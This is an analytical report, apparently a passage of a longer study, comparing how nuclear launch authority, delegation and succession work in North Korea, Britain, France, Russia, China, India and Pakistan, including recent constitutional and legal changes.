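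The old constitution gave Kim command of "all armed forces" without mentioning nuclear forces separately. The new Article 89 keeps that general command, explicitly gives him command of the nuclear forces, and allows him to delegate their use.

| | Nuclear forces law, September 2022 (Article 3) | Constitution, March 2026 (Article 89) |
|---|---|---|
| Who commands the nuclear forces | Kim alone, as president of State Affairs | Kim, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission (the same office) |
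| Role of the nuclear command organisation | Assists Kim | May receive authority from Kim to use nuclear weapons |
| Automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system | Yes | Not in this article |

Several news outlets missed this difference. In May 2026, after a briefing by South Korea's intelligence service, they reported that North Korea had just made automatic retaliation a constitutional rule. Fox News quoted the sentence about an automatic and immediate strike as an "updated provision". The News, a Pakistani newspaper, attributed the same sentence to "the revised Article 3 of the nuclear policy law", which is a statute and not the constitution. The wording closely matches the 2022 law. The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* had covered the provision in September 2022, when it was new.

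Nuclear policy was also already in the constitution. Parliament had voted to add it two and a half years earlier, as DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023) reported.

The mistake probably came from confusing two provisions. In *North Korea's constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, Bulin reports an interpretation from the South Korean press that connects them. On this reading, if Kim delegates his authority, a commander he has appointed can decide on retaliation, which gives the automatic-strike provision a basis in practice. That is a reasonable theory of how the two might work together, but Article 89 does not contain the older clause.

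Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul, told The News that "Iran was the wake-up call" for North Korea, because American and Israeli attacks had just killed much of the Iranian leadership. The war with Iran began about three weeks before North Korea's parliament adopted the new constitution, so it may have influenced the delegation clause, but it cannot explain the automatic-strike rule, which dates from 2022.

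Experts disagree about whether delegation is new. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) describes Article 89 as North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear command. 38 North's *Quick Take* says that the article very probably just publicises existing plans, and that devolved authority was already in the 2022 law. Both can be partly right. The known clauses of the 2022 law do not mention delegation, but they provide for a strike that Kim has not ordered at the time, and somebody would have to carry it out. A state can also keep its war plans secret for years, so the absence of the word in 2022 is only weak evidence that authority had not been delegated in practice.

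Article 89 is looser than some summaries of it. Its wording is that the chairman "may" delegate authority over nuclear use. The Institute for the Study of War at one point writes "should", which would make delegation something like a standing instruction instead of an option. 38 North describes authority for a counterstrike, but the article is not limited to retaliation and does not require Kim to be dead, out of reach or under attack. On paper, he could delegate authority for first use at any time. Whether he has delegated anything is unknown, and he may not want to after spending years gathering power in his own hands.

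Kim has a practical reason to delegate launch authority. In *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, Han (2026) cites an estimate of 60 to 100 weapons, and the Institute for the Study of War notes that North Korea is spreading its weapons across more kinds of launcher. Mobile units hiding in remote areas are harder to destroy, but they may lose contact with the capital. If only Kim can release the weapons, one successful strike on him might prevent any of them from being launched.

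Outsiders know very little about who would verify Kim's order. Han thinks that simulated tactical strikes show advanced proficiency in authenticating orders. The drills suggest that some procedure exists, but they are poor evidence of how well it works because North Korea stages and publicises them. Several generals might take part in the decision, including the chief of the general staff and the commander of the missile forces. No outsider has identified a counterpart to the British authenticators or the French security chain, and North Korea does not claim to have a two-person rule.

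Officials who wanted to resist Kim would also have little constitutional support. According to 38 North, the new constitution no longer allows parliament to remove him, and it lets him dismiss the premier and the head of parliament between parliamentary sessions. A British prime minister, by contrast, can lose office.

### If an attack kills the leader

Britain has no constitutional line of succession for a prime minister. Instead, the prime minister may choose up to three "nuclear deputies" from the government, in a fixed order, and their names are secret. During the Cold War there were usually two at a time, and foreign, defence and home secretaries were among those chosen. Britain suspended the practice after the Cold War and brought it back in 2001. Royal Air Force Strike Command also had standing authority in the Cold War to retaliate after a nuclear attack if it could not reach the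 prime minister or any deputy.

The letters of last resort are for the case in which no government is left to give an order. Since 1972 each prime minister has drafted four of them, one for the commander of each missile submarine. According to Lewis and Tertrais, the options that officials have put to prime ministers include these:

- commit the forces
- do not commit them
- make the most reasonable choice
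- place yourself under allied command

Lewis and Tertrais list the letters as predelegation, but this describes only some of the options well. A prime minister who writes "commit the forces" has already decided, and the commander carries out the order. An instruction to "make the most reasonable choice" passes the decision to the commander, who becomes the sole decider, in a submarine, with far less information than a prime minister would have had. A letter that forbids retaliation gives the commander no authority. Because an enemy does not know which letter is on board, deterrence may work nearly as well with any of them. The weakness of the system is that the prime minister has to choose in peacetime, without knowing who will attack or why.

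In France the president of the Senate takes over until an election, normally held within 35 days, and has full authority to order a nuclear strike in the meantime. If the president of the Senate is also unavailable, the constitution gives the president's functions to the government collectively. Taken literally, this would replace one decider with a whole cabinet when there may be little time to meet. The Defence Code has a more practical rule. If the president, the president of the Senate and the prime minister are all unavailable, defence powers pass to the defence minister, and then to the other ministers in the order listed in the decree appointing the government.

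France also has secret procedures for a nuclear emergency. In the 1960s the order of succession was public, with the prime minister first and the defence minister second. Experts generally believe that the prime minister still comes first, but they are less sure about the defence minister. Each president may reportedly also name a "last resort" authority, whose identity is kept secret. An enemy who wanted to disable the French deterrent by killing everyone who could authorise its use would not know how many people to kill, or which ones. But the forces would need some way to recognise a successor whose role hardly anyone knew about, and how they would do so is not public.

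North Korea has no comparable public list of successors. After Kim Jong Il died in 2011, the regime took a week to appoint a new supreme commander. In 2019 Lewis and Tertrais guessed that Kim Jong Un's successor might be his sister, his older brother or the regime's second-ranking official. A week is far too long if the weapons are meant for retaliation after an attack on the capital, so the automatic-strike clause and the power to delegate partly substitute for a line of succession.

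How "automatic" the strike would be is uncertain. Lee, in the APLN commentary, warns that reading delegation or predelegation into the 2022 clause may go too far. He compares the clause with Perimetr, the Russian system for retaliating after an attack on the leadership, and expects North Korea to try to build something similar in the long term. Ankit Panda, an American expert on North Korea's weapons, suggested to The Business Standard that Kim might instead designate a senior official to authorise strikes if he were killed. Panda's version seems more likely for now, because North Korea's early warning is weak, as Lee notes, and a machine that launched nuclear weapons on poor sensor data would endanger the regime. The new power to delegate also fits better with a plan that relies on people. But no public evidence settles the matter, and officers under a standing order could act almost as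 rigidly as a machine if they expected punishment for hesitating.

The British letters and the French succession rules apply once the leader is dead or out of reach. North Korea's clause can apply sooner, because it requires only that an attack has put the command system "in danger". The attack does not have to be nuclear, and Kim may still be alive. *북한 新헌법의 의미* (차 and 한, 2026), a paper from the Asan Institute in Seoul, therefore reads the clause as permitting a nuclear strike in response to any attempt on the leadership. Someone would have to judge that such an attempt was under way, perhaps from a few explosions near a headquarters and a dead telephone line. If that person were wrong, North Korea could start a nuclear war without an order from Kim, the only person who can lawfully give one.

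## Russia and China: orders that pass through a general staff or a party commission

Russia and China often appear on lists of states where several people must agree to nuclear use. The main evidence for Russia is that the defence minister and probably the chief of the General Staff, the country's most senior officer, have nuclear briefcases like the president's. For China, it is that the nuclear forces answer to a party commission. Neither fact shows that anyone can stop the leader. Russian law is clear about who decides, but outsiders know little about how the order would be transmitted. In China, it is not certain which person or body has the authority.

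### The law and the machinery in Russia

Russian law gives the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. The constitution makes the president head of the armed forces, and the 2014 military doctrine leaves nuclear use to the president. The 2020 policy on nuclear deterrence has the same rule (Reuters factbox, *What is the chain of command for potential Russian nuclear strikes?*, 2022), and Vladimir Putin kept it in the revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024. None of these texts requires anyone else's consent.

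Technical accounts of the command system are more complicated. The most important are Blair's, published in the 1990s, and those of Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet missile forces whose 2003 book is a main source for Lewis and Tertrais. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book edited by Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, mostly follows Blair and acknowledges in a note that there is "almost no information" about the Russian system. These accounts describe a late Soviet design, which Russia seems to have inherited and may have changed since.

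### How a Russian order would travel

In a surprise attack, satellites would detect the missile launches and radars would confirm them. The early-warning centre would then send a "missile attack" signal to the General Staff. Radars can trigger this signal alone, because the satellites do not cover every possible launch site, but a radar-only signal probably has to meet stricter criteria and requires longer tracking. Terminals called Krokus would show senior officers the estimated size of the attack and the areas where the warheads would land.

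The signal also activates Kazbek, a communications network for the country's leaders that became fully operational in 1985. They use it through portable terminals called Chegets, which the press calls "nuclear briefcases". A Cheget connects the president with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and sends the president's orders to the General Staff. It has no launch button. In January 1995, a Norwegian research rocket triggered the activation of Boris Yeltsin's Cheget.

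An order then goes through three stages, if the accounts are put together:

1. *The preliminary command.* The president, as supreme commander, has the parts of the command network connected so that they can carry a launch order. This launches nothing, but officers probably cannot send the launch order without it.
2. *The permission command.* This is the authorisation to use nuclear weapons. Yarynich writes that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff prepare it together.
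3. *The direct command.* The General Staff, which holds the codes, sends the launch order to the forces. The order contains much the same codes as the American launch message.

The direct command travels on one network to the land-based missiles and on another to aircraft and submarines. Until at least the early 1990s, the General Staff and the commanders of the forces had to send two different codes as an extra form of authentication. Where the command is received, two officers have to act at the same moment.

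Lewis and Tertrais point out that a president already in a command post could order a launch without a Cheget, and that a president with a Cheget could not launch anything without the General Staff. In Blair's account of the Soviet system, the president and the defence minister had the right to use nuclear weapons, while the chief of the General Staff and the commanders of the forces together had the ability. Those officers could therefore have stopped a launch by doing nothing, even if they had no right to.

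The command post in these accounts no longer has the same role. In December 2014, a new national defence command centre took over from the General Staff headquarters that had run the armed forces for fifty years, according to a paper published by IST (2020), an American think tank. The new centre has a section for the strategic nuclear forces, but it is not publicly known whether the launch procedures changed at the same time.

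### Whether the minister or the chief can block an order

Accounts conflict over whether the president needs the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to authorise a launch. According to Russian Life (2025), a magazine about the country, the president gives the main authorisation, but confirmation must also come from the other two briefcases, which would make the minister and the chief full authorisers. *Strategic Command and Control*, an older page by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), says that permission can come from the president, the minister *or* the chief, and that the General Staff could start a missile attack without any politician's approval. Each of the three briefcases might therefore be necessary for a launch, or any one might be enough. FAS elsewhere places ultimate authority with the president and calls the extra briefcases "a bit of a mystery".

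Blair's account is evidence of a veto, at least for the Soviet period. Until 1991, he wrote, the president and the minister each had to send a code, and the chief combined the two and added his own. Any of the three could have stopped the order by withholding a code. Lewis and Tertrais think that if these procedures are still in force, nuclear use may be impossible without the minister and the chief. Yarynich's account is weaker evidence, because by "together" he may mean either that all three have to agree or only that all three are on the line. He also does not mention a Cheget for the chief.

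The most specific evidence of a military veto concerns a first strike. In the Soviet system, the supreme commander could not issue the launch order and codes until the early-warning system had produced its "missile attack" signal. In a first strike there would be no incoming attack to detect, so staff at the central command post would have to generate the signal by hand, on orders from both the supreme commander and the defence minister. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* concludes that the military leadership could in this way prevent the supreme commander from deciding alone on a first strike.

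If that is still true, Russia has multi-step authorisation for a first strike and something close to sole authority for retaliation. The division makes sense, since a first strike is usually less urgent, but it offers no protection against a false alarm, because a false "missile attack" signal would unlock the launch order just as a real one would. The minister's veto may also be weak, because the president can dismiss a defence minister and, when planning a first strike, might have days to find a more willing one.

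Whether a launch required all three leaders or only one mattered during the attempted coup of August 1991, when plotters including the defence minister cut off Mikhail Gorbachev's communications at his holiday residence. If all three had to act, the Soviet Union had lost its normal way of ordering a launch, but if any one of them could authorise it, the defence minister had that power.

The extra terminals may be meant as backups rather than vetoes. Lewis and Tertrais write that the Soviet Union designed the Chegets to guarantee that a launch order would get through, which is the "always" side of the dilemma. They also suggest that the defence minister may have one as an emergency successor, to act if the president is dead. However, the legal successor is the prime minister, who does not have a Cheget in any of these accounts. After an attack on Moscow, the prime minister might therefore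 have the authority to order a launch while the defence minister had the equipment.

The minister might also be able to block some weapons by withholding their warheads. The 12th GUMO, a defence ministry directorate that answers directly to the minister, handles the warheads that land and air forces would receive before use. Lewis and Tertrais could not establish whether releasing those warheads requires a separate order or whether the launch authorisation covers it.

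Under the constitution, Dmitry Medvedev, president from 2008 to 2012, could have authorised nuclear use without the approval of Putin, who was then prime minister. Whether the General Staff would have acted on Medvedev's word alone depended on its loyalties, which a diagram of the command system does not show.

On the public evidence, Russia's president has sole legal authority to order nuclear use. The defence minister, and perhaps the chief of the general staff, may be physically able to block an order, most plausibly for a first strike, but the best evidence for this is about thirty years old. Specialist accounts stop short of claiming that all three must always confirm an order.

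### Perimetr

The APLN commentary compared North Korea's clause on retaliating after an attack on the leadership to Perimetr, Russia's last-resort system. In the form that Russia is thought to have deployed, humans give the order, although articles about Perimetr often call it a doomsday machine.

Lewis and Tertrais list three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The Kremlin or the General Staff has activated the system.
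- There have been confirmed nuclear detonations on Russian territory.
- The officers on duty have lost all contact with the political and military leadership.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives nearly the same conditions for any retaliatory launch without a direct order from the top leadership. In that account, the supreme commander must have given permission in advance, probably early in the conflict and at the same time as the preliminary command. Detectors then check for seismic signals and other effects of nuclear explosions. If all the conditions are met, officers at the central command centre or a reserve one can launch with their own codes.

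Perimetr would send the launch order by command rockets, which carry transmitters and broadcast the order and the codes for 20 to 50 minutes over the areas where the missiles are based. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their crews, and submarines and bombers can probably receive the signal too. The automatic part of the system therefore comes after the decision to launch. The United States had comparable communication rockets until 1991.

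Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version. A leader would have activated it at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would then have launched by themselves unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. This version apparently never entered service, because of the danger that nobody would be able to stop it. The deployed version instead allows a small group of officers to order a launch if the leadership goes silent.

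Perimetr is therefore a form of predelegation, and according to Lewis and Tertrais probably the only one that Russia uses. It could make a leader less hasty, because a president who doubts a warning can activate the system and wait, knowing that retaliation is still possible if the warning proves true. A false radar signal alone would not meet the system's conditions, which include a nuclear explosion on Russian soil. But the officers in the bunker might not know who had attacked, or whether surviving leaders elsewhere were trying to end the war.

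### Who has authority in China

Xi Jinping is president of China, general secretary of the Communist Party and chairman of the Central Military Commission. The chairmanship probably matters most for nuclear weapons, because the commission directs the armed forces and official Chinese texts since 2000 have placed the nuclear forces under its direct command. The party and the state each have a Central Military Commission, but the two usually have the same members.

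China's constitution gives the chairman of the Central Military Commission overall responsibility for its work, an arrangement called the "chairman responsibility system". The party added the same principle to its charter in 2017. The other members advise the chairman and run parts of the military, and no public rule lets them outvote him. Lewis and Tertrais think the nuclear decision would probably be Xi's alone because he is the commission's only civilian, but the chairman responsibility system seems a better reason for the same conclusion.

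Chinese military writing is less clear about who can order a launch. A 2004 text assigns launch authority to the "highest command authority", which could mean the chairman or the whole commission. Two charts in the same text show the launch command coming from the *Tongshuaibu*, roughly the supreme command, which may be neither the commission nor any other body outsiders can identify. The Union of Concerned Scientists discusses the text, drawing on work by the China specialist Gregory Kulacki.

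A third candidate is the Standing Committee of the Politburo, the small group at the top of the party. In 2003 the American scholar David Shambaugh described it as the body commonly believed to have the final say, and in 2007 Ta-chen Cheng wrote that it is supposed to approve nuclear use in principle. If its approval is required, China has multi-step authorisation. But both scholars wrote before Xi came to power, and Lewis and Tertrais think only that he might consult the committee, perhaps as a formality, if there were time.

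The question of which of these bodies decides has mattered before. Hu Jintao became general secretary in November 2002 and president the following March, but his predecessor, Jiang Zemin, chaired the party's military commission until September 2004. If the chairman decides, Jiang kept control of the nuclear weapons for almost two years after he handed over the party leadership.

### Codes, warheads and submarines

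The lower part of the Chinese chain has several checks. In Shambaugh's account, a missile brigade needs separate messages from the commission and the General Staff before it can launch. John Lewis and Xue Litai, two historians of the Chinese military, describe special codes and a multi-step procedure. A launch stops automatically if any step fails verification, and some steps need at least two authorised officers.

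China has also traditionally stored its warheads and missiles separately, under different commands. According to Kulacki, the highest command authority sends a separate order to each command. This is the two-chain form of the two-person rule, and it hardly restrains the leadership, because both orders come from the same authority. The two messages Shambaugh describes may not be independent either, because in 2016 Xi replaced the General Staff with a Joint Staff Department inside the commission, so both messages might now come from one organisation.

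The Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, also practises a procedure called "skip echelon", in which a high headquarters sends orders straight to the launch units. This saves time and leaves fewer headquarters that an enemy could destroy to block an order, but it also means that fewer officers can question the order before it reaches the crews.

Submarines are harder to fit into this system because a submarine on deterrent patrol has to carry its missiles with the warheads already on them. The researcher David Logan set out three possible arrangements. The navy could control both the submarines and the missiles, the Rocket Force could take over both, or the navy could run the submarines while the Rocket Force kept control of the missiles and warheads. The last would keep two chains of command on one submarine. Experts largely disagreed about which arrangement China would choose.

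### Early warning and the time to consult

For most of its nuclear history, China did not plan to fire quickly. After an attack, it could fit warheads to its missiles and retaliate hours or days later, so its leaders had time to meet. In 2017, the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote that China could not launch on warning because it lacked the radars and satellites to detect an attack, but noted signs that China was considering the option. Since then, the Pentagon has reported to Congress that China is working towards what Chinese writers call an early-warning counterstrike, with new warning satellites, large radars and hundreds of missile silos.

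A missile can launch on warning only if its warhead is already on it. For each missile China keeps ready to do this, it has therefore given up separate warhead storage, its clearest physical safeguard. The political safeguard would also weaken, because China's leaders, like an American president, might have only a few minutes to decide. The Standing Committee could hardly meet in that time, and even a conference call with the whole military commission would be difficult.

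China could keep the decision partly collective by having the Standing Committee approve nuclear use in advance. Cheng's "approval in principle" might refer to such a decision, taken in peacetime or early in a crisis, which would leave only the final order to the chairman. But a committee that agrees in advance to retaliate against a nuclear attack has not judged whether a particular warning is real. Xi and whoever briefs him would have to make that judgement, which is the one that matters in a false alarm.

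China does not have to launch on warning just because it has built the option to do so. A leader who knows that enough mobile missiles and submarines will survive can wait for the first explosions before responding. No public evidence shows what Xi would do, or whether officers rehearse the decision with him.

### A commission with two members

The commission that took office in 2022 had seven members. Li Shangfu, then defence minister, lost his seat in 2023. He Weidong, a vice chairman, and Miao Hua, the military's top political officer, lost theirs in 2025. In January 2026, China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. It removed both from the state commission in August, according to The News International's *China removes top generals from Military Commission* (2026). The Politburo expelled them from the party in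 September.

Only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin remain on the commission. The party's Central Committee met in late October, confirmed 33 expulsions and promoted Zhang to the Politburo, but its communiqué announced no new commission members. The commission itself had submitted the reports on 16 of the disgraced officers, including two of its own members. On 4 November, still only two of the seven seats were filled, according to Mann's *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026). The next party congress is due in the second half of 2027. James Char, a security scholar in Singapore, does not expect Xi to fill the vacancies before then, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026).

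The purge's effect on nuclear authority depends on which account of the rule is correct. If the chairman decides alone, the purge changed nothing in law. If the Standing Committee has to approve, that check formally remains, because none of the 33 people expelled belonged to it. The purge matters most if the commission has to agree as a body. No quorum for a nuclear decision is publicly known, so two members may be enough, in which case a collective decision would need only Xi and one general whom he has just promoted. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) notes that this general also has a post in the body that enforces discipline in the armed forces. He could disagree with Xi, but it would be unwise to count him as an independent check.

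Xi has also lost people who could have argued with him. Zhang Youxia was the son of a close friend of Xi's father and the most senior officer with combat experience, which he gained in the 1979 war with Vietnam. Outsiders do not know whether he ever contradicted Xi on nuclear matters, but he was better placed to do so than most. Liu headed the staff that would probably pass a nuclear order from the commission to the missile units.

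Other officers have taken over much of the work. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) found that newly promoted generals run key commands and that acting or unconfirmed officers apparently hold many other senior posts. The army's newspaper has long promised that AI will not replace commanders, but *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) argues that the newspaper may no longer be able to keep that promise.

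Tian Shichen, a former defence ministry official who now heads a Chinese think tank, told The Straits Times that removing corrupt officers makes the forces more cohesive and effective. He also rejected the view that Xi has concentrated personal power, saying the military has always answered to the party. The purge may well have made officers more obedient. That could help with authentication, because they are less likely to act without orders, but it is less reassuring if the order itself is a mistake. The official charges against Zhang and Liu included undermining the party's absolute leadership of the military, which gives other officers a strong reason not to question an order from the chairman.

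China has no known procedure for passing on launch authority if Xi dies or cannot be reached. A different person ranks second in each of the three hierarchies he heads. In 2019, Lewis and Tertrais expected the sudden loss of a Chinese leader to set off a succession crisis. The commission had two vice chairmen then and now has one, Zhang Shengmin. If he and Xi died in the same attack, the commission, which officially commands China's nuclear forces, would have no members left.

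## India, Pakistan, Israel and NATO: decisions by a council or by more than one government

In India and Pakistan the official rule names a council, and several governments would be involved in any use of the American bombs that NATO allies would carry. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons and has published no rule, but outside accounts describe a decision that involves at least two people. On paper these are the best examples of multi-step authorisation, but "a council decides" can mean that every member has a veto, that the members vote, or that they give their opinions and the chair decides.

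### India's two councils

Most of what India has officially disclosed is in a short statement the Indian Prime Minister's Office (2003) released on 4 January 2003. It describes a Nuclear Command Authority with two councils. The prime minister chairs the Political Council, "the sole body which can authorize the use of nuclear weapons". The national security adviser chairs the Executive Council, which provides "inputs" for the decision and carries out the Political Council's directives.

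India's Executive Council reportedly includes the heads of the armed services, the intelligence chiefs and the heads of the nuclear and missile programmes. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, described its powers as "recommendatory". The council gives advice and carries out decisions, but it cannot authorise nuclear use. India's generals therefore have no seat on the body that decides, unlike Pakistan's.

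The statement gives no voting rule or quorum for the Political Council and names no members apart from the chair. Arms Control Wonk's *Command & Control in South Asia*, an analysis from 2009, noted that India had not officially released the membership of either council. Dawn listed as members the prime minister, the ministers for home affairs, finance, external affairs and defence, and the national security adviser. That fits the attendance reported by Rediff, an Indian news site, for the Political Council's first meeting in September 2003, about eight months after the announcement. Officers described the meeting as a "routine review". The Executive Council had been meeting regularly in the meantime, so the advisers had more practice than the ministers responsible for deciding.

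It is harder to establish whether the council votes or the prime minister decides. Lewis and Tertrais cite a 2014 Times of India article that called the process "collegiate" but said the prime minister makes the final decision. They also cite a more authoritative text, the joint doctrine that the Indian armed forces published in April 2017. It describes the Political Council as the only body that can decide nuclear issues, and also states that the ultimate decision to authorise use "rests solely with the prime minister".

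The official text of 2003 gives the power to the council, while that of 2017 gives it to the council's chair, the prime minister. The prime minister may have to consult the council but be free to reject its advice. Or the 2017 wording may be imprecise, since it comes from a military publication, which could hardly overrule a statement by the government's most senior ministers. The first reading seems more likely, because the 2017 doctrine is the only official text that addresses the point, and because an Indian prime minister chooses the other ministers and can dismiss them. If so, India has sole authority with a duty to consult, and its system is closer to Britain's than the 2003 statement suggests.

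The national security adviser may have more practical power than the ministers. Narang, whom Lewis and Tertrais quote, thinks the prime minister may be unable to release the weapons without the adviser, who links the political leaders to the Strategic Forces Command, the military organisation that runs the nuclear forces. Lewis and Tertrais infer that the adviser may authenticate the order. An adviser who refused could delay it, but the prime minister appoints the adviser, just as the French president appoints the general who authenticates a French order.

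India used to have a stronger physical check. Two civilian organisations, the Department of Atomic Energy and the defence ministry's research agency, kept the warheads until an order came, so the armed forces could not launch a nuclear weapon without them. According to the 2017 doctrine, the Strategic Forces Command controls all the warheads as well as the missiles and aircraft. If that is accurate, one organisation can now do what used to take three. A former head of the command has said that release needs dual authorisation "at every level", but this two-person rule applies to those who carry out the order.

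India's declared policy is to use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack on its territory or forces, or after a major chemical or biological attack. A government that keeps this promise does not have to act on a warning alone, so its ministers have time to meet. However, the policy also commits India to "massive" retaliation, so the ministers would start their meeting with an official response already specified.

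India also has no legally designated successor to a prime minister who dies in office. The 2003 statement refers to "alternate chains of command" for retaliation, and a well-informed Indian commentator has written of an alternate command authority that would take over. Its membership is secret.

### Pakistan's National Command Authority

Pakistan has disclosed much more about its council, which General Pervez Musharraf set up in February 2000, a few months after he took power in a coup. A presidential ordinance of December 2007, which Business Recorder's *National Command Authority established* (2007) printed in full, gave the council a legal basis. The ordinance listed eleven members, but section 4 gave "all the powers and functions of the Authority" to the chairman, who was the president. He could delegate them to anyone he thought appropriate. Pakistani law therefore left the decision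 to one person while the country's officials were describing a collective system.

Parliament replaced the ordinance with the National Command Authority Act in 2010. The Act made the prime minister chairman and changed the wording on powers. According to a summary in The News International, the powers rest with the Authority, and the chairman exercises them on its behalf. This weakens the chairman's position compared with 2007, but it does not clearly require the other members to agree.

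The Act gave the Authority nine members. Five were civilians: the prime minister and the ministers of foreign affairs, defence, finance and the interior. The other four were the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, who coordinated the three armed services, and the chiefs of the army, navy and air force. The members meet as the Employment Control Committee to decide on nuclear use, and the foreign minister is its deputy chair.

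The well-known consensus rule comes from officials' statements, and those statements do not agree with one another. Lewis and Tertrais found three versions:

- In 2003 the Authority affirmed the principle of unanimity.
- In 2004 Mahmud Ali Durrani, a Pakistani general, wrote that a decision would need consensus, "with the chairman casting the final vote".
- In 2008 Khalid Kidwai, who ran the Authority's secretariat, said that a majority would be enough if consensus proved impossible.

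If the vote had to be unanimous, any of the nine members could block a launch. Under majority voting, five votes would be enough, and the prime minister could lose. If the four officers voted together, they would need only one of the five civilians to join them. The phrase about the chairman's final vote could mean that the prime minister breaks a tie, or that the prime minister has the last word whatever the others think.

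Lewis and Tertrais count five civilians and four officers on the committee, plus the officer who heads the secretariat, which gives the military a tie at most. The 2010 Act also reduced that officer from a full member to the Authority's secretary. Their count therefore does not support their conclusion that the military would in effect decide because it has a majority, but there are better reasons to expect the military to prevail.

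The military has controlled Pakistan's nuclear programme since the army overthrew Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto in 1977, according to *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (Khan, 2019). Feroz Hassan Khan is a retired Pakistani brigadier who worked in the secretariat of the National Command Authority. He writes that when both the president and the prime minister resigned in 1993, the departing president handed all nuclear matters to the army chief. From 2008 to 2013, the prime ministers who chaired the Authority had little power even among civilians, because President Asif Ali Zardari made the important decisions. Nawaz Sharif's party promised in 2013 to reform the Authority but did not do so.

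Other outside experts agree with Khan. NTI's *National Command Authority (NCA)* quotes the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank, which expects the military to prevail in a war or crisis. Arms Control Wonk wrote that the power to decide "rests in uniform", whichever civilian is chair. These are forecasts, since Pakistan has never had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. There is some precedent for real discussion, because a cabinet committee of ministers and commanders met several times before the nuclear tests of May 1998, though it had days to do so. Lewis and Tertrais also think the generals would want civilians to share the responsibility.

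### The Strategic Plans Division

The Authority's secretariat is the Strategic Plans Division. Khan describes a staff of more than 100 officers under a three-star army general. They draw up the nuclear plans, oversee weapons development, guard the storage sites and control the movement of the forces. If the council ordered a launch, the division would send the order and release the codes.

In peacetime the division stores the warheads separately from the missiles. A former official told Lewis and Tertrais's sources that the enabling code is "divided between three people". These three people are not known to have a right to refuse the council's order.

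The division also influences what the council knows. The joint headquarters it belongs to combines satellite images, drone footage, intelligence and reports from the three services into one common picture for the leadership. The finance minister, for example, would have few other sources to compare it with. The nine members can still disagree about what to do, but because they all see the same picture, they are less likely to notice errors in it.

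In 2012, after a cruise missile test, the Pakistani military announced that it had used a "fully automated" command and control support system. The announcement described a system that informs decision-makers around the clock and tracks a missile's flight, and did not refer to automated launch decisions.

The council's control is firmest while the weapons are in storage. Pakistan developed its short-range Nasr missiles, which can reach 60 to 70 kilometres, to stop an Indian ground invasion. They would have to leave storage and move close to the front to be useful. Khan thinks Pakistan would probably tilt towards "partial pre-delegation" in a war, with the commanders who hold assembled weapons also holding instructions for what to do if communications fail. Pakistani officials insist that central control would continue in all circumstances. If Khan is right, the council would make its most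 important decision when it sent the weapons out, possibly days before anyone had proposed using one.

Pakistani officials also described a line of succession to Lewis and Tertrais. They said the foreign minister would replace an absent prime minister, and authority would pass to a military officer only at the seventh level, after six other people were dead or out of reach. Some prime ministers have also served as foreign minister, and in that case the first substitute would be absent too.

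### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Pakistan's parliament passed the 27th Amendment to the constitution within days of its introduction, and the president approved it on 13 November. The amendment made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, eligible for a new and more powerful post, Chief of Defence Forces, which he formally took up in December while remaining army chief. The *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025*, as published in The Gazette of Pakistan (2025), abolished the office of joint chiefs' chairman from 27 November and provided for a Commander of the National Strategic Command. The prime minister appoints the commander from among the army's generals, on the army chief's recommendation, and no court may question the choice.

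On 24 July 2026 Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif appointed General Aamer Raza, who had been the army's chief of general staff, as the first commander (The Express Tribune, *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank*, 2026). The army law sets a three-year term but lets the prime minister decide the other conditions of the job. How the commander's work relates to that of the Strategic Plans Division is not public.

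Pakistan's National Command Authority Act continued to give the chairman a seat for almost nine months after the post was abolished. Both houses of parliament passed an amendment on 20 August 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Parliament passes Defence Forces Act* (2026), and backdated it to 27 November 2025.

The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) replaces the chairman of the joint chiefs with the army chief and Chief of Defence Forces throughout the original Act. It also removes the army chief's old seat, so that the post is not listed twice, and adds the new commander as a member.

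| | Ordinance, 2007 | Act, 2010 | Act as amended, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | President | Prime minister | Prime minister |
| Who has the powers | The chairman | The Authority, with the chairman acting on its behalf | No change |
| Military members | Joint chiefs' chairman, three service chiefs, head of the Strategic Plans Division | Joint chiefs' chairman, three service chiefs | Army chief and Chief of Defence Forces, navy and air chiefs, Commander of the National Strategic Command |
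| Who may receive delegated powers | Head of the Strategic Plans Division, or anyone the chairman chooses | Joint chiefs' chairman, head of the Strategic Plans Division | Army chief and Chief of Defence Forces, head of the Strategic Plans Division |

There are still five civilians and four officers, but the officers are probably less independent of one another because one of them is now appointed on another's recommendation.

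The last row may matter more, though it got little press attention. Under the 2010 Act, the prime minister may, after consulting the Authority, delegate any of its powers to two named officers, who may pass them further down. The amendment changes the title wherever it occurs, so the army chief is now one of the two. A prime minister could lawfully give him authority over nuclear use, within limits the prime minister sets. Nothing public indicates that any prime minister has done so.

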